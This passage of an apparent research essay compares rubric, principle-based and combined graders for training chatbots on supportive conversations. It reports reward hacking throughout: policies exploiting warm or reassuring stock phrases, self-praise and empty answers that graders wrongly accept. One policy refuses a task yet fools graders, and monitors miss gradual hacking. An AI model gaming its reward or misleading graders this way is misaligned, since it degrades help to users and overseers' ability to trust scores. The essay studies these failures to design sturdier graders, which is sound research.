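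Being larger didn't protect a model, as the seven-billion-parameter Qwen accepted only 9%. Adding 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences, labeled as wrong, to a grader's training data brought the rate close to zero. Newer models have improved unevenly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single symbol as the correct answer to 84.7% of mathematics problems but accepted almost no other empty answer. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the tested answers on at most 1.5% of problems.

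Such tests measure what fools a grader, but a policy can only exploit something that it writes at least occasionally. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated what they call exposure:

exposure = how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the grader wrongly accepts it

Researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems with seven graders. The 14 empty or deceptive patterns they studied were so rare in the model's normal output that they had to plant them in its earlier training data. The model went on to exploit a pattern in 12 of the main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest rate of wrongful acceptance in only six. In a later test, the model came to favor a pattern that the grader accepted 61% of the time over one accepted 90% of the time, because it produced the less accepted pattern several times as often.

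Nobody would need to plant reply F, because chatbots already write reassuring sentences in many supportive replies. Even a mild preference for such sentences could give F high exposure. Lyu and colleagues also saw exploitation only on hard problems, where the policy seldom earned a reward without a trick and an accepted trick gained about 2.6 times as much advantage. If this carries over, stock reassurance would gain most in conversations where the policy rarely says anything useful, and those are probably the conversations where users most need a useful reply.

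Wang, Hao and colleagues studied a similar question with a test environment called CHERRL. One grader scores replies against a rubric, and a second checks for one feature the researchers chose. The reward is the rubric score, plus 0.5 if the feature appears. The researchers define the onset of hacking as the step at which the gap between the full reward and the rubric score is large and the feature is common in high-scoring replies.

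In the paper, a bias's discoverability is how quickly a policy reaches this point, and its exploitability is how quickly the behavior spreads afterward. The table shows the onset for each planted bias during training of a four-billion-parameter model. The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, and a value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful replies than in unsuccessful ones.

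| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm closing remarks | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Health questions | A fixed structure | None | |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | A fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 |
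| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instruction following | Warm closing remarks | None | |

On both tasks, the model picked up features sooner when they tended to accompany good replies. Rewarding a good reply also rewards the features that come with it, so such a feature is already slightly more common before the bonus becomes the main cause of its spread. Features that were easier to write also seemed easier to exploit. When asked, the model produced the warm tone 98.7% of the time but the fixed structure only 66% of the time, and the structure spread most slowly.

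On health questions, the model learned to exploit the grader's bias toward warmth before any other planted bias. It never did so in instruction following, where warm remarks are rare. In supportive conversation, where warmth and quality are even more closely correlated, one would expect the model to learn this quickly. The damage could also go unnoticed. Training with the warmth bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to only 43.2, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but the two versions scored almost the same on Arena-Hard.

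CHERRL's main score came from a rubric, so using an itemized rubric does not remove a bias that is added to the reward separately. But the researchers added that bias as a bonus after the rubric scoring, so their experiment can't show whether scoring item by item makes a grader less swayed by warmth.

They also built an agent to estimate from training logs when the hacking began. It compared replies from early and late in a run, guessed what the shortcut was and narrowed down when it started, without seeing how the reward was divided. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and it placed the start of the warm remarks at step 75 instead of 68. General-purpose coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined sampled steps in isolation, missed the hacking in all three health runs. A single warm reply looks harmless, and the problem is visible only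 when thousands of replies start to end the same way. All six runs contained hacking, so this test doesn't measure false alarms, and real graders have many biases at once.

### Does a vague principle protect itself?

Some developers might hope that a broad principle is harder to game because it doesn't list specific behaviors to reward. With an itemized rubric, "I fully respect your autonomy" can earn the same two points in every conversation that has an item for respecting autonomy. With a principle about the user's long-term interests, the grader has to work out what would help each user. Encouragement to wait might be right for one user and wrong for the next, so a stock phrase would raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another, and the training updates would partly cancel. The grader could also mark down a trick that no rubric writer had foreseen.

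The policy learns from the grader's scores, which reflect the grader's biases as well as the principle. The principle favors different qualities in different conversations, while the biases stay the same. If the principle's effects cancel out across conversations, the biases are the most consistent thing left to learn. A vague principle may give the biases more influence, because a grader that can't determine which of two responses better serves the user still has to choose, and it may choose the one that sounds more caring.

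The existing evidence favors this counterargument but is incomplete. The principles in Constitutional AI were broad, and too much training still produced stock reassurance. The policy that Kundu and colleagues trained on the good of humanity learned to send people to experts. Liu and colleagues' graders followed general rules, and policies exploited them too. These cases show that vagueness doesn't prevent exploitation, but they leave open whether it delays exploitation, because none of them compared a vague principle with a detailed list scored item by item while keeping everything else the same.

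A developer could also vary the grader's prompt. *AgentTune* (2026) describes software that picks the prompt at random for each request so that a policy can't adapt to one wording. This should help against exploits that depend on the wording, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged. The false refusals that Liu and colleagues found persisted when the prompt's format, content and structure changed. Blocking a known exploit may not be enough either. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the first pattern that a policy had exploited, the policy exploited another one instead, with a delay of only 10 to 20 steps.

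To separate the two explanations, researchers could train copies of one policy on the same supportive conversations with the same grader, using a different broad principle for each copy, such as protecting relationships or encouraging independence. The copies should come to give different advice if the principles determine what they learn, but drift toward the same length, tone and reassuring phrases if the grader's habits do. Another copy, trained on an itemized rubric, would show whether the list slows that drift or only changes the phrases. People who had no part in the training would need to compare the replies at several points along the way, since Liu and colleagues' policy fooled two strong models into crediting it with an essay it had not written.

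## What each kind of grade lets people inspect and dispute

Liu and colleagues' policy refused to write an essay and still scored well. Anyone who read the reply would have seen the problem, but nobody can read every reply in a training run, so people who want to catch such failures also have to inspect the grades. Chen and colleagues say that rubrics make assessment "transparent and decomposable", but people want transparency for different reasons. An outsider may want to know what the developer rewards, a developer may want to find the part of a score that went wrong, and a clinician or user may want to dispute a particular standard. All of them need to know whether the reason given for a score actually produced it.

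The sources on these questions come mostly from law, education and scientific question answering, so applying them to supportive conversation is an inference.

### What an outsider can read

Published principles are the easiest to read, and anyone can object to a two-sentence principle about the user's long-term interests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* contrasts this with training on human ratings, where the values come from thousands of separate choices by crowdworkers. It adds that the gain in transparency is limited, because the model still has to interpret the words. Someone who had read the principle about long-term interests could not have predicted whether reply A or reply B would win.

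A rubric gives more detail about each case, but there can be too many rubrics to read. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, had a model write about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of five to ten items, for a total of between half a million and a million items. If a developer published them all, outsiders could check only a sample.

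They could more easily read the instructions for the model that writes the rubrics. In this case, the instructions required questions that test deep understanding and weights that reflect each item's contribution to overall quality. These are broad principles too, and the model has to interpret them.

Written rationales are the least useful for learning what a developer rewards in general, because each one describes a single reply. An outsider who looked for patterns across thousands of them would learn only what the grader tends to write.

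### Two grades for reply B

Suppose a reviewer has the five-item rubric from earlier and knows only that reply B scored 8 out of 12. Two items are worth three points and three are worth two, so B must have met both three-point items and one two-point item, but the reviewer can't tell which two-point item. A score of 6 is more ambiguous. Reply D earned it by offering a step and avoiding the unfounded claim about the sister. A reply that did neither, but acknowledged the user's feelings, respected her choice and mentioned outside support, would also score 6.

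The individual marks are much more informative. The reviewer can see that B lost two points for not respecting the user's choice and two for not mentioning outside support. After rereading B, she may decide that the grader was too strict about the choice. She may also notice that no item covers the three drafts.

Bhattarai and colleagues give a formula that traces the gap between two replies to particular items:

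difference in reward = sum over all items of (item's share of the total weight × difference in marks)

Each mark here runs from 0 to 1. A leads B by 2/12 on the choice and 2/12 on outside support, which make up the whole 4/12 gap. The developer can use this breakdown, but the policy receives only the total.

The weights alone can give the wrong idea of what training rewards. In this rubric, the concrete step and the unfounded claim carry half the points, but all four replies got full marks on both, so the three lighter items decided the ranking. A reviewer therefore needs the marks for the whole group. Over a full run, she could count how often each item separated the replies and which kinds of reply it favored.

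Suppose a holistic grader gives reply B "8 out of 10, because it helps her think". This rationale identifies a merit that the five-item list omits, and a counselor who believes that B's question would only delay the user again can dispute that claim directly. But a reviewer can't tell from it which sentence helped, why B lost two points, or whether B would have scored higher if it had told the user that the decision was hers. If reply C also gets an 8, the reviewer can't tell whether the grader ignored the added sentence about a counselor or liked it but disliked the extra length. A longer rationale would help the reviewer answer these questions only if it gave the grader's actual reasons for the score.

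### Whether the stated reason moved the score

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the score. A grader can write a sensible explanation that isn't faithful, partly because of the order in which it writes. Each word a language model writes can depend only on what came before it. The grader in the experiment by Bhattarai and colleagues had to return item scores, a total, the maximum and a brief justification. If it wrote them in that order, the justification could not have affected the scores.

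When a grader gives its reasoning before its score, the reasoning can affect the score, as it did in Constitutional AI. But the reasoning may still not be faithful, because the grader might favor a reply for its warmth from the start and then produce an argument that leads to the same choice.

Training may make this worse. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues arguing that reinforcement learning from human feedback may discourage faithful explanations. One possible reason is that raters can't see what happened inside the model, so they reward explanations that sound convincing. The argument is about language models in general, not graders specifically.

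Fan and Yoon's deletion test offers indirect evidence about graders' explanations. Most awards remained after the content that the item required was deleted. If the graders had justified their original awards by pointing to that content, most of the awards would not have depended on the reason given. But even more awards remained after generic statements were deleted, so in many replies either part may have been enough to earn the credit. An explanation that cited only the required content would then have been incomplete rather than false.

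Human judges can also decide first and find reasons later. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed involuntary sterilization. In Sunstein's view, Justice Holmes favored the outcome because of a very general principle of public welfare, then used analogies to justify it. A grader could use a principle that broad to defend either reply A or reply B.

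A reviewer can test a rationale by editing the reply. She could delete B's question about what the user wants her sister to do, then have the grader score the reply several times. If B still gets an 8, the question probably wasn't the reason for the score. She could then restore the question and delete "You sound hurt, and tired of carrying this around." If the score falls to 6, warmth influenced the score more than the rationale suggests. Deleting a sentence also changes the reply's length and flow, so she would need to compare the result with the effect of deleting an unimportant sentence.

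The same test works for item marks, and the results are easier to interpret because the item specifies which edits should change the mark. A developer can test a published principle by replacing it with an unrelated one, such as a preference for formal language. If the rankings hardly change, the grader wasn't relying much on the principle.

### Rules, standards and the cost of deciding

Legal scholars have a similar debate about rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says the difference is that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires after they act. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, while standards tend to take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later.

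*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates this question of timing from how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behavior. The two are easy to confuse when comparing rubrics and principles. A long rubric can still contain standards. "Mentions outside support" is close to a rule, but "doesn't say more than the user needs" leaves the grader to decide what the user needed.

Bhattarai and colleagues divided the work in a way that fits Kaplow's account of costs. A 120-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics once, and a 20-billion-parameter model applied them to 2,048 replies at every training step. Writing good rubric items takes more skill than applying them, so it makes sense to use the larger, more expensive model for the step that happens only once.

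The comparison is less exact for prompt-specific rubrics. A speed limit applies to every driver, whereas a rubric about one quarrel applies only to the replies in that conversation, so the work of writing it is spread over far fewer decisions. Itemized rubrics can also take more work to apply, even though each item may be easier to judge. Yazdani and colleagues marked each item in a separate request, which takes many requests per reply, while a holistic grader needs only one.

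Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires than to follow a standard that gets its content later. A policy usually doesn't read the rule and has to learn it from rewards. An item that a grader applies consistently should be easier to learn than one it reinterprets in each conversation. But this consistency makes the item easier to exploit as well as to meet.

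### Disputing a standard

A clinician might object to the item about outside support, arguing that a chatbot shouldn't recommend a counselor every evening. If the developer agrees and removes the item, they can use simple arithmetic to update the scores of replies that the grader has already marked. The clinician might also argue that B and C do respect the user's choice, since both leave the decision open. The table shows the effect of these two changes.

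| Reply | Original score | Without outside support | B and C also credited for respecting her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/12 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| B | 8/12 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| C | 10/12 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| D | 6/12 | 6/10 | 6/10 |

After both changes, A no longer has an advantage over B. But changing the weights could never put B ahead, because A meets every item and so gets full marks under any weights. Someone would have to add an item that B meets and A doesn't, such as one about the three drafts. The clinician therefore needs to be able to propose new items as well as object to existing ones.

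The result of disputing a holistic grade is harder to predict. The clinician can argue that the user needs something other than help thinking, and the developer can add a sentence to the principle. But the developer then has to rescore the replies, and the new sentence may change scores in conversations nobody had complained about.

People can also dispute principles before training starts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes an Anthropic experiment that gathered suggestions from 1,000 people and reduced them to 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. The principles that won majority support would govern the model for everyone, including people who voted against them. One disagreement was over whether the common good should come before individual preferences, which resembles the choice between protecting the sisters' relationship and helping the user assert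 herself.

People sometimes accept the same two values but dispute which should come first. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin to recommend meta-principles for how a model should balance conflicting values. For example, a meta-principle might put respect for the user's decision first unless someone is in danger. A rubric's weights also balance values, but they apply the same trade-off to everyone the rubric covers. A meta-principle can specify when the priority changes, though the grader still has to recognize the situation.

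Clinicians and users could instead dispute how particular cases were decided. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes a University of Washington project that began with real legal questions. Researchers asked experts which of several chatbot responses they preferred and what would change their minds. A language model then created new versions of the cases by changing details the experts had named, such as a person's age, and members of the public judged responses to them. At the time of the essay, the team had not yet used the cases to train a model.

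In the quarrel example, the developer could keep the message the same but vary whether it is the user's first or third draft, or whether the sister has been abusive. A panel would choose a reply for each version, and the grader would consult those choices. Counselors might agree that B is better after three drafts without agreeing on a theory of the user's interests, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

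Cases are also ambiguous, because a new conversation resembles every earlier one in some respects and differs in others. A grader might match the sister case to an earlier one because both involve siblings, even though the repeated drafts matter more. The essay also criticizes the project for letting experts choose the dimensions, which can leave out considerations that matter to other people.

Judges give reasons that later judges can use as precedent. A grader's rationale usually doesn't serve as precedent, so its explanation for grading one reply need not constrain how it grades a similar reply later. Saving disputed cases with the reasons for their grades would give clinicians precedents to cite. Users would still need a way to see the standards and object to them, which neither a rubric nor a principle provides by itself.

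### Does publishing the criteria invite gaming?

Teachers have long had to decide how much to tell students about grading criteria. Many universities consider publishing them good practice, and some require it. The introduction to *Transparency in Assessment*, a collection edited by Jönsson and Prins, summarizes research suggesting that explicit criteria can improve students' performance, reduce their anxiety and help them regulate their own learning. It also notes that sharing criteria remains contested.

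Torrance (2007) describes a possible drawback of clear criteria in *Assessment as learning?*, a study of academic and vocational courses in British schools and colleges, work-based training, and adult education. The criteria supported widespread coaching, practice and feedback, which raised achievement. But they also encouraged an instrumental attitude, and Torrance concludes that "criteria compliance" had come to replace learning. A rise in grades could therefore reflect both useful teaching and a narrower education.

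Students in such courses can read the criteria or learn about them from teachers. A policy learns from the reward, so publishing a rubric doesn't expose the policy to it. Putting the rubric in the policy's prompt does, and training the policy on example replies written to satisfy the rubric can reveal it indirectly. Wang, Shi and colleagues started with such examples when they trained the policy whose replies often included assurances of their own quality.

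Bhattarai and colleagues limited the policy's input further. Their grader, which they compare to an examiner with an answer key, received the question, the reply, the rubric and the source passage. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, so it had to produce the right terms and findings from what it had learned instead of copying them from the passage.

The trained policy nevertheless earned 71.7% of the available points on rubrics held out of training, up from its starting point. It also improved on four tests of mathematics and scientific reasoning that didn't come from the same documents. Bhattarai and colleagues expected it to learn behaviors that many rubrics reward, such as precision, step-by-step justification and suitable expressions of uncertainty, more than facts from particular passages.

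A policy can learn a hidden rubric this way because differences in reward show which features the grader rewards. For example, reply C scored two points higher than B because it included a sentence about a counselor. After enough conversations like that, the policy routinely suggests counselors, even though it was never given the rubric item "mentions outside support".

Useful habits, such as careful use of evidence, and stock phrases can both spread this way. Keeping the rubric hidden prevents only direct copying.

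Hidden material could help a grader assess supportive conversation. For example, a counselor could read all two weeks of messages and write private notes for the grader. The notes might say that the user drafts angry messages when she is afraid to call her sister. The grader could then recognize that a question about calling was well chosen, but it might also reward a reply that asserted this fear without any basis in the conversation. If many notes described the same pattern, the policy could learn to make that guess about everyone.

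Such notes would also make a grade harder to dispute. A counselor who sees only the conversation and the rubric might not understand why a question about calling earned points, and the user might want to correct the note. The developer could show the notes to the counselor and the user but keep them out of the policy's prompt. A developer can also publish a rubric for clinicians to examine without showing it to the policy. Keeping the rubric secret from clinicians would do little to stop the policy from exploiting it, because the policy learns from the scores.

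## Graders that combine a list with an overall judgment

A grader can combine a list with an overall judgment. The list gives a clinician specific items to dispute, and the overall judgment can reward behavior the list doesn't mention, such as a question about three drafts. The developer has to decide how much each part can change the reward.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 scientific ones. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, each working from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items, and the model that wrote them labeled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The experiment compared five ways of having GPT-4o-mini score the policies' replies.

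| Method | What the grader reads besides the prompt and reply | How the reward is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | Nothing | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| Rating against a reference | A reference answer | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| RaR-Predefined | Four general items, the same for every prompt | Equal-weight average of the marks |
| RaR-Explicit | Items written for the prompt | Weighted average: essential 1.0, pitfall 0.9, important 0.7, optional 0.3 |
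| RaR-Implicit | Items written for the prompt, with their labels | One rating from 1 to 10 |

RaR-Implicit did best overall. Besides the relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench mentioned earlier, it gained up to 7% over the plain rating on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It did only slightly better than rating against a reference. RaR-Predefined, the weak fixed list, covers only whether a reply is correct, complete, concise and useful. Gunjal and colleagues found the fixed weights of RaR-Explicit easier to interpret but brittle.

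A smaller experiment helps separate the value of the list from that of the reference answer behind it. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Implicit aggregation, list written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Implicit aggregation, list written by people | 34.8% |
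| Implicit aggregation, list written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a reference answer, without any list, gained 7.8 points, about two thirds of the 12-point gain in the last row. A list written without that answer did about as well. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed rating against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. The message to the sister has no reference answer, so the 32.0% result is more relevant to supportive conversation. That result is still well above the plain rating. The choice of rubric writer made only a modest difference, with policies scoring between 31.1% and 34.2% when six models wrote lists without reference answers.

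The policy scored 37.2% both with and without pitfall items. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble anticipating the mistakes that matter. Another possible reason is that the instructions for the rubric writer required every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In a published example about treating acidosis, the pitfall penalizes a reply for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection. Although phrased as a penalty, that item checks whether the reply includes something, so the null result is weak evidence about items that would penalize lecturing or piling up suggestions.

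Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. But the full method, apparently unchanged, scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, so a difference of one or two points may be noise.

The researchers also varied the grader. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model as the grader, the policy scored 26.7% with a list and 22.0% without one. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%. The list made little difference with the Qwen graders that had 14 billion parameters (25.0% against 24.9%) or 32 billion (26.2% against 25.4%). The list raised the score most with the smallest grader, but the benefit didn't fall steadily with size.

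### A stricter test of the same comparison

GPT-4o-mini graded the replies both in training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would also have scored higher on the test. This is a concern because the later Scale AI study found that stronger models rejected many of the awards that GPT-4o-mini gave to the policies trained with its grades. HealthBench also grades with lists of items, which favors a policy trained to satisfy lists. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids both problems because its answers are right or wrong, but it tests scientific knowledge, not conversation.

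The winning grader read a list and then gave one overall rating, so the result would not favor a pure rubric or a pure principle even without these problems. That grader's lead over RaR-Explicit is evidence for letting a grader weigh the items.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests that last point more strictly. Doubao-mini supplied the rewards, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results on physician-written criteria not used in training. Both policies trained on the same medical lists. The weighted sum produced the fall from 54.1 to 26.0 described earlier, while implicit aggregation ended at 36.7. When the policy had eight billion parameters instead of four, the score fell from 62.5 to 29.5 with the weighted sum and to 47.6 with implicit aggregation. Letting the grader weigh the list prevented a good part of the decline on these criteria, but not all of it.

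### Protocol-level rubrics

The same paper proposes another way to combine items, a protocol-level rubric that groups a checklist of 20 to 30 items into two to five dimensions. The dimensions follow the phases of a clinical protocol, because its steps can't substitute for one another. Advice to drink water, for example, doesn't make up for missing an emergency. For triage, the dimensions are ruling out emergencies, working out what is wrong, and deciding what the patient should do next.

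A model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. The description ends with a failure clause, which names something that voids the dimension whatever else the reply contains, such as delaying urgent care. The grader gives each dimension a single yes or no:

reward = (weights of the dimensions met) ÷ (weights of all dimensions)

Grouping changes how much a single item adds to the policy's expected reward. Suppose five equally weighted items form a rubric's only dimension, and a policy meets each item half the time, independently of the others. If it becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one item, its expected reward rises by 2 points out of 100 under a weighted sum, but by only 0.6 under a grouped reward that requires all five items. If the policy meets each of the other four items 90% of the time, the grouped reward rises by 6.6. With grouping,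 a policy therefore gains more from completing a nearly finished dimension than from meeting an easy item elsewhere.

The researchers checked these incentives before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a checklist item without analyzing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but the protocol-level reward by only 2.2. Recommending a needless high-risk test left the weighted sum almost unchanged and lowered the protocol-level reward by 5.8. Deleting the answer's key advice, the most serious of these edits, lowered the weighted sum by only 0.9 points and the protocol-level reward by 2.2. Paraphrasing alone moved the rewards by about one point, so even the protocol-level grader barely penalized the missing advice.

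The table shows what training with each reward did to the four-billion-parameter policy. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific items.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Items grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 |
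| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Every method that stopped rewarding items one at a time helped, but shortening replies alone did not. The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential, because a version with partial credit for each dimension scored 36.3. Merging everything into one dimension scored 36.9, but in about two thirds of the groups every reply then received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those groups.

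The protocol-level policy also still scored well below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. Its reward still adds up the dimensions, so extra material can raise it, and the policy's replies averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. When judges compared the replies without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to prefer the protocol-level policy to the untrained model, while GPT-5.6-luna strongly preferred the untrained model. A policy trained to imitate example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better on the physicians' criteria than the policies trained with any of these rewards. It reached 66.3, though it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam.

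General dialogue is the closest of the paper's four subjects to personal conversation, though its prompts were ordinary chatbot requests rather than requests for support. Training with the weighted sum lowered general dialogue scores by 7.1 points on a separate measure of whether replies are focused and suited to the user. Training with protocol-level rubrics lowered them by 0.3 points.

Grouping can also make a poor item more damaging. Suppose a developer puts acknowledging the user's feelings and respecting her choice in one group, and the concrete step, outside support and the unfounded claim in another. Under the earlier strict reading, reply B fails both groups because it neither says the decision is hers nor mentions a counselor. Its score falls from 8 out of 12 to zero, the same as the curt reply D. Reply C passes the second group and scores 8, so the sentence about a counselor now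 adds eight points instead of two. The actual method rewrites the items as it groups them, which might soften that requirement, but it must still assign every item to a dimension.

### Vetoes around an overall score

A failure clause voids one dimension, whereas a veto voids the whole reply:

reward = 0 if any veto applies; otherwise, the overall score

This suits mistakes that a reply's other strengths should not offset, such as the invented claim about the sister's envy. The original rubric's penalty was too small to deter that claim.

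A veto should cover something narrow enough for the grader to recognize reliably, because a mistaken veto removes the entire reward. If a grader wrongly applies each veto to 2% of good replies, and these mistakes are independent, about 4% of good replies lose their reward with two vetoes and about 18% with ten.

In GRPO, a veto also affects the advantages of the replies that pass. Suppose replies A, B and C have overall scores of 7, 8 and 8, and the fourth reply in the group triggers a veto and scores zero. The zero lowers the average and widens the spread, so the advantages are +0.37 for A, +0.67 for B and C, and −1.72 for the vetoed reply. Training then reinforces A, largely because of the vetoed reply's zero. If the vetoed reply instead scores one point below the lowest passing reply, the advantages are −0.30, +0.90, +0.90 and −1.51. The vetoed reply still ranks last, but training now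 favors B and C over A more strongly.

### A constitution broken into questions

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, built vetoes into a constitution. They had language models turn three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions grouped under 40 dimensions. Of these, 42 are yes-or-no gates, such as whether the reply avoids a serious violation. The grader answers the others with letter grades, which the method converts to numbers from 1 for an A to −1 for an F.

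A dimension scores −1 if the reply fails any of its gates. Otherwise, it gets the lowest of its letter grades. The method averages the dimensions within each principle and then combines the three averages:

reward = min(harmlessness, (helpfulness + honesty + harmlessness) ÷ 3)

A reply that scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and −0.2 for harmlessness has an average score of 0.5, but its reward is −0.2 because high scores on the other principles can't offset the negative harmlessness score.

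Dineen and colleagues say that a single safety violation caps the reward, but averaging weakens that cap. If ten harmlessness dimensions apply and a reply fails a gate in one while scoring 1 in the other nine, its harmlessness score is 0.8, so the violation lowers the score very little. A true veto would have to apply the minimum to the dimensions before averaging them.

The policy also writes a draft, reflects on it and revises it, and the training reward adds the scores of both versions plus ten times any improvement. If the revision scores 0.8, the reward is 3.4 when the draft scored 0.6 and 14.2 when the draft scored −0.6. The policy can therefore raise its reward by writing a worse draft, even though none of the 167 questions rewards a worse draft.

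Dineen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that readily produced harmful replies, using the same model as the grader. After 100 updates on harmful prompts, attacks succeeded up to 68.7% less often. The trained model also did better on several safety benchmarks than a policy trained with direct preference optimization for the same number of steps. That policy learned from pairs of safe and unsafe replies rather than from a grader applying the whole constitution at once, and it didn't draft and revise. The experiment is therefore evidence that the system can reduce harmful replies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of breaking a constitution into questions.

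The questions are the same for every conversation, so none can be about this user's three drafts. A general question could cover whether the reply uses what the user has said about her situation, which B does and A doesn't, but the grader would still have to find the drafts itself.

### An overall factor that scales the item total

A developer can also multiply the item total by an overall quality score between 0 and 1, as Fan and Yoon's reward partly does. The next table does this for the sister example, using the earlier overall ratings divided by ten as the quality scores. The padded reply is B plus every extra tip and reassurance that the rubric rewards, and its quality score of 0.4 is invented.

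| Reply | Item total | Quality factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/12 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| B | 8/12 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| C | 10/12 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| B, padded | 12/12 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

Multiplying by the factor puts the padded reply below B, which the item total alone would never do. But A still comes first, and C still beats B because C includes a sentence about a counselor. Multiplying limits how much padding can raise a score, but it doesn't correct the list.

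*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a related idea by adding an overall item instead of using it as a multiplier. The item measures whether a reply answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Adding it to the weighted sum raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2, and adding it to the protocol-level rubric raised it from 36.8 to 43.1. Coverage didn't fall in either case. The researchers left the item out of their method because it nearly duplicates the criteria used in the test.

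The grader seemed to apply this item mainly as a penalty for extra detail. It marked the item unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and for 81.7% after the researchers added terms from the rubric. Deleting the answer's most important sentence raised the rate only to 57.1%. In supportive conversation, a grader like this might penalize the padded reply but not a shorter one that dropped B's question.

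### Lists that change during training

A policy has more trouble exploiting a list that keeps changing. *Rubric Dropout* describes training that leaves out a random share of the items at each step, using the same remaining items for every reply to a prompt. Late in training, an eight-billion-parameter policy trained with about half the items left out averaged 30.1% on difficult health conversations and 57.4% on research questions, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% without dropout, as scored by a stronger model than the training grader. The best scores during training differed much less, so the main benefit was a slower decline afterward. Leaving out 60% of the items did worse on the health conversations than leaving out none. Dropout can't reward a quality that the list never mentioned, but Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add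 items as training proceeds. At each step, a model compares eight pairs of replies, each pairing one from the current policy with one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new items, about eight per prompt after removing duplicates. On tests of general requests and science, policies trained this way did up to 8% better than those trained on fixed human-written rubrics. If replies to the user with the angry message started to accumulate tips, such a comparison could produce an item against that, provided the comparing model judged the tips to be a fault and not an improvement.

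### A combined grader for the angry message

The following design uses vetoes for serious mistakes, implicit aggregation for the reward, and item marks only for diagnosis. Nobody has tested it. For each reply, the grader does three things in separate requests:

1. It answers two veto questions. Does the reply make a claim about the sister's motives or character that the conversation doesn't support? Does it overlook or play down a sign that someone is in danger?
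2. It reads the two weeks of messages, the principle about the user's long-term interests and a short list of considerations, including the three drafts. It then rates the reply from 1 to 10. The developer repeats this request four times and averages the ratings, which makes ties less common.
3. It marks the five original items. These marks go into a log and never into the reward.

A reply that triggers a veto gets one point less than the lowest-rated reply that passed. All the ratings below are illustrative.

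| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim about the sister | No | No | No |
| Overlooks danger | No | No | No |
| Average overall rating, used as the reward | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Advantage | −1.22 | +1.22 | 0 |
| Item marks, logged only | 12/12 | 8/12 | 10/12 |

B now becomes more likely and A less likely, and C's extra sentence no longer helps it. But this order follows from the assumed ratings. A grader that judged that the user kept losing her nerve could rank A first, and the design would not prevent this.

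The item marks rank the three replies in the opposite order, which gives a developer a reason to read the replies. Over a whole run, the log can also show a change that the ratings don't. If the share of replies that mention a counselor rises from 20% to 90% while the average rating climbs, the policy has probably learned a habit. The log is useful for this partly because the marks don't directly affect the policy's reward. It would be less useful if the developer kept adjusting the training until the marks looked good.

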